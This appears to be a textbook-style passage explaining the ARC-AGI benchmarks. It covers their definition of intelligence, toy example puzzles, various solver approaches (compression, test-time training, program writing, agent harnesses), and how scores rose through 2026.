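The AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 together with a definition of general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and to solve new problems that the system was neither designed nor trained to solve. On this view, a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can write a skill into a system or train the system on enough data to acquire it. A fair comparison must also account for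 what the learner knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule. A solver usually sees about three example pairs of input and output grids, then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input. The designers assume only what they call core knowledge, which children usually have by the age of four. It includes the idea of an object, simple counting and recognising whether one thing encloses another.

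ARC Prize, the foundation that runs an annual competition on the puzzles, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. To compare scores, one has to know which set of puzzles they come from. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, including the answers. The semi-private set is hidden, but it has been used to test commercial models, so some of its puzzles may have leaked. The private set decides the competition and has been used only there. During the competition, the "public leaderboard" shows scores on the semi-private set.

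### Two rules that fit the same examples

Here is a puzzle far simpler than the real ones. Each grid is a single row of six cells, where B is blue, R is red, G is green and a dot is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | B B B · R · | B B B · · · |
| Example 2 | · G · B B · | · · · B B · |
| Test | B · R R R · | ? |

The rule "keep only the longest bar" fits both examples and gives · · R R R · for the test. "Keep only the blue bar" also fits both, but gives B · · · · ·. Each of the six cells can take ten values, so there are a million possible output rows, and for every one of them some rule fits the examples and produces it. This is Mitchell's argument again, with grids instead of yes/no labels.

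A third example in which a green bar was the longest would rule out the blue rule. Without it, a solver could use its two attempts to submit both answers. The scoring covers only the output grid, so a solver can also reach the right answer with the wrong rule. "Erase every bar that is one cell long" gives the same test answer as "keep only the longest bar", though the two rules give different answers on other rows.

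A solver has to guess which rule the puzzle's designer had in mind. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this means finding the simplest rule that fits the examples, and that ARC therefore tests one specific kind of problem. It also points out that several puzzles use logical operations, such as AND and OR, that are missing from the official list of core knowledge.

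### Compression and search

We can make "simplest" exact by measuring the length of each rule. Suppose a small programming language has 32 equally likely commands, so each command takes 5 bits to write. If "keep, longest" takes two commands and "keep, colour, blue" takes three, the first rule is 10 bits long and the second 15. Each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, so the longest-bar rule starts out 32 times as likely as the blue-bar rule. A language with a single command for "blue bar" would make the two rules equally likely, so the prior depends on the choice of language.

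Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the puzzle, meaning a short program that leaves few errors to correct. It uses built-in pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to guide what it tries. An evolutionary search then alters candidate programs, keeps the better ones, and ends with a range of possible answers weighted by probability.

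AlexNot solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, cost about $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot needed no training data because its designers had supplied the relevant concepts. Because anyone can inspect the public puzzles, the score does not show how well those concepts would suit hidden ones. AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, while NVARC alone scored 24.03% on the private set. The sets differ, but the gap suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles.

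Training a neural network can also serve as a search for a short description. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, starts with random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time. Its training objective is roughly the sum of the information in the code that represents the puzzle, the information in the network that decodes it, and the remaining errors. Gradient descent on this total replaces a search through programs. With only 76,000 weights and about 20 minutes per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

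CompressARC has no pretraining, but it still has a strong bias. Its objective favours short descriptions, and its network has built-in symmetries, much like the equivariant networks discussed earlier.

### Small networks trained on the puzzles

Other small networks learn from many puzzles at once. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps a draft answer and a set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times using the question, the draft and the current notes, then revises the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. According to Chollet and colleagues, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million weights.

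They present TRM as an example of a refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution using feedback. An independent researcher who writes as mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, disputes that the loop explains the score, because an ordinary transformer without one reached 44% after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. mvakde also objects to the figure of 7 million weights, which leaves out the separate list of numbers TRM stores for each variant of each puzzle. These lists add hundreds of millions of trainable weights and could work partly as a lookup table.

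In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, an earlier post, mvakde explains that the transformer trains on the example pairs of all the puzzles, including those in the evaluation set, whose test answers stay hidden. It receives each pair as one sequence, together with a list of numbers specific to the puzzle. When it answers, it receives only the test input and that list, so any information it has about the rule must be in the list or in its weights. Each cell's coordinates are its row, its column, and whether it belongs to the input or the output, so an output cell shares two of its three coordinates with the input cell in the same place.

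mvakde then removed or changed one ingredient at a time.

| Version of the transformer | Score on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set |
|---|---|
| Full version | 44% |
| Also trained to predict the input grids | about 40% |
| One coordinate per cell instead of three | 24% |
| No list of numbers for each puzzle | 24% |
| Trained on each puzzle separately | 20% |

The table shows that the two changes to the representation mattered far more than training on the input grids. In the earlier post, mvakde had wrongly guessed that this training explained most of the success. Three coordinates make "this cell stays where it is" an easy rule to express, much as the fourth feature made the true rule easy to express in the toy world at the start.

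The last row shows how much training on other puzzles helps. Trained on one puzzle at a time, the transformer did about as well as CompressARC, and training on roughly a thousand puzzles together more than doubled its score. Baxter's theory predicts this kind of gain from related tasks. Training runs also differ in which puzzles they solve. Several runs together solved 55%, so the network can solve some of the 56% that a single run misses.

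Each puzzle also appears in many altered copies, rotated, reflected or with its colours swapped. With the background colour fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. A grid also has eight orientations, so there are about 2.9 million versions of each puzzle. The earlier transformer used up to 800 versions of each.

The copies add a prior as well as data. In the bar puzzle, swapping blue and green turns the first example into G G G · R · → G G G · · ·. "Keep only the blue bar" fails on this copy, but "keep only the longest bar" still works. Since all copies share one list of numbers, training favours rules that do not depend on a specific colour. This should help with most puzzles and hurt on those where the rule depends on one. mvakde dislikes the method, regarding it as human knowledge added by hand.

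Larger networks trained from scratch have since done better. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a network with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, more than the previous year's overall winner scored on the private set.

### Adjusting the weights for each puzzle

Test-time training updates a network's weights again for each new puzzle, usually after the network has trained on many others.

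1. Make altered copies of the new puzzle's example pairs by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them.
2. Train the network briefly on these copies.
3. Ask it to solve several altered copies of the test input.
4. Undo the alteration in each answer and submit the two most common results.

This is fine-tuning on about three examples, starting from the earlier training. The final vote works because a correct rule tends to give the same answer for every copy, while wrong answers tend to differ.

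*ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, a set of models published by N8python, gives an idea of how much these steps add. A transformer with 50 million weights got 9.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set right when it gave one answer without any adjustment. With test-time training and 128 altered copies, the same network reached 47.75%. Part of the difference comes from scoring, which allowed two answers instead of one, and the experiment does not separate the effect of training from that of voting. A larger network, with 440 million weights, scored only 9.25% without adjustment, although it had trained on less data.

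According to Chollet and colleagues, test-time training produced the top competition scores in 2024 and 2025. NVARC, the 2025 winner, also trained on many computer-generated puzzles, so its prior knowledge included extensive practice on similar tasks, even though each test puzzle gave only a few examples.

### Writing programs and checking them

Another approach is to have a pretrained language model propose a rule, write it as a short Python program and run the program on the example pairs. *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* shows a typical sequence in which a model's first program fails to reproduce the first example, the model suggests that the rule might involve gravity, and its second program passes.

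Pretraining shortens the search here. Suppose a rule chains four steps, each chosen from 100 possible operations, which gives a blind search 100 million candidates. If a pretrained model picks the right operation 30% of the time at each step, about one attempt in 123 succeeds, and checking each attempt takes very little compute. But both rules for the bar puzzle would pass the check, so the choice between them still depends on which one the model is more likely to propose.

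Repeated attempts can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that it scored 54% with software from the company Poetiq that has the model revise its solutions repeatedly, at $31 per puzzle, or about 38 times the cost.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the 2026 competition, which allows no internet access. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to fit on four modest graphics cards. Several agents work separately on each puzzle, writing and testing programs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It had twelve hours for the competition's 240 puzzles, or three minutes each. People take a median of 2.3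 minutes per attempt.

Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single one. One of the submissions also used weights trained further by reinforcement learning, so even this system's advantage does not come only from general pretraining and search.

| Solver | What it brings to a new puzzle | Puzzles tested | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Built-in core knowledge, preference for short programs | Public evaluation | 13.33% |
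| NVARC | Pretraining, generated puzzles, test-time training | Private | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Both of the above | Semi-private | 31.53% |
| Network with 76 million weights | Training from scratch | Semi-private | 35.69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | General pretraining, repeated revision | Semi-private | 54% |
| Frieder's agents | General pretraining, program writing and checking | Semi-private | 87.22% |

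### From 3% to 91%

Every kind of system scored lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first version of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the new version, gives scores on both as of May 2025. The human figures come from a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 76% | 60% |
| ARChitects (2024 competition, test-time training) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
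| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model | 21.2% | 0.9% |

The designers treat scores below 5% as noise. The new puzzles usually combine two or more rules, which makes them harder for everyone. As a rough check, a solver that handles one rule 76% of the time would handle two in a row 58% of the time, close to the 60% that people score. The same calculation for o3 gives 28% for two rules and 15% for three, both far above its actual score of 3%.

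mvakde concludes that language models had learned to solve the first kind of ARC puzzle and had not gained a general ability to reason. That fits the figures for 2025. It is less clear how much it explains now, since models have since mastered the second kind too, and a solver that needs practice on each new format may still need less of it each time.

As of December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the open competition with 91.25% on the private set, as Faisal reports, and four teams passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold. Their systems run offline, and the code is open. Leaked answers probably don't explain this result, because the private puzzles are the best protected.

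It is harder to rule out that a model has learned ARC's typical rules and its designers' taste in training, which it can do without seeing any private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons at length, referred to the colours of ARC grids correctly although its input contained only digits and no mention of ARC. Its training evidently included a lot of ARC data. Chollet and colleagues think such familiarity with ARC helps models but cannot say by how much.

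Under Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, a solver earns credit for what it learns from three examples, after allowing for everything it learned before. ARC scores do not adjust for that earlier learning. ARC Prize does report the cost of solving each puzzle, but mvakde objects that this leaves out the cost of pretraining, which can bring the test puzzles within what a model already knows. The resources used vary enormously. mvakde's transformer learned from about a thousand puzzles for 67 cents in total, including training. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that an early version of o3 used 172 times the computation of its standard setting to raise its ARC-AGI-1 score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

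### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The player no longer gets examples and has to create them by acting. The score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a baseline set by first-time human players, and 100% means matching that baseline on every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

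Scores on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% for the best model in March to 7.78% in July and 62.7% in September. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two figures, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the third. All three depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games show how much the harness matters.

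| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness, which keeps the model's reasoning | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent software with a written model of each game | 85.1% |
| Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program | 95.35% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the first gap to memory. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn without the hypotheses it had already tested. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, and the model then used a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted general settings like these as fair, provided that companies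 state them and their cost.

The higher scores come from treating each game as a search for a program. In Schema, the model decides what the objects are, writes code that predicts the effect of each action, tests the code against the moves so far and uses it to plan. The software described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) makes the model attach a prediction to every batch of moves, so each batch also tests a prediction. Schema's score of 95.35% is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues replayed games that scored below 80 with a stronger setting and kept the better result.

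Newer models need less of this help, and some use the same technique unprompted. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. At its highest setting, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that keeps its reasoning, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports similar gaps between the two harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3% and 100%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (49.8% and 97.5%).

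By this measure, GPT-6 Astra learns a new game from less experience than most people do. But the measure counts only experience within the game. People already have years of experience with games and everyday objects, and the models have been trained on a large part of the written record, so neither starts from core knowledge alone.

Harnesses also contain priors, since their designers could study the public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) calls the private games the decisive test of whether such tools are general or have only adapted to the public ones. Entries in the 2026 competition had to run offline on limited hardware. The winning team scored 72.56%, and the Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.
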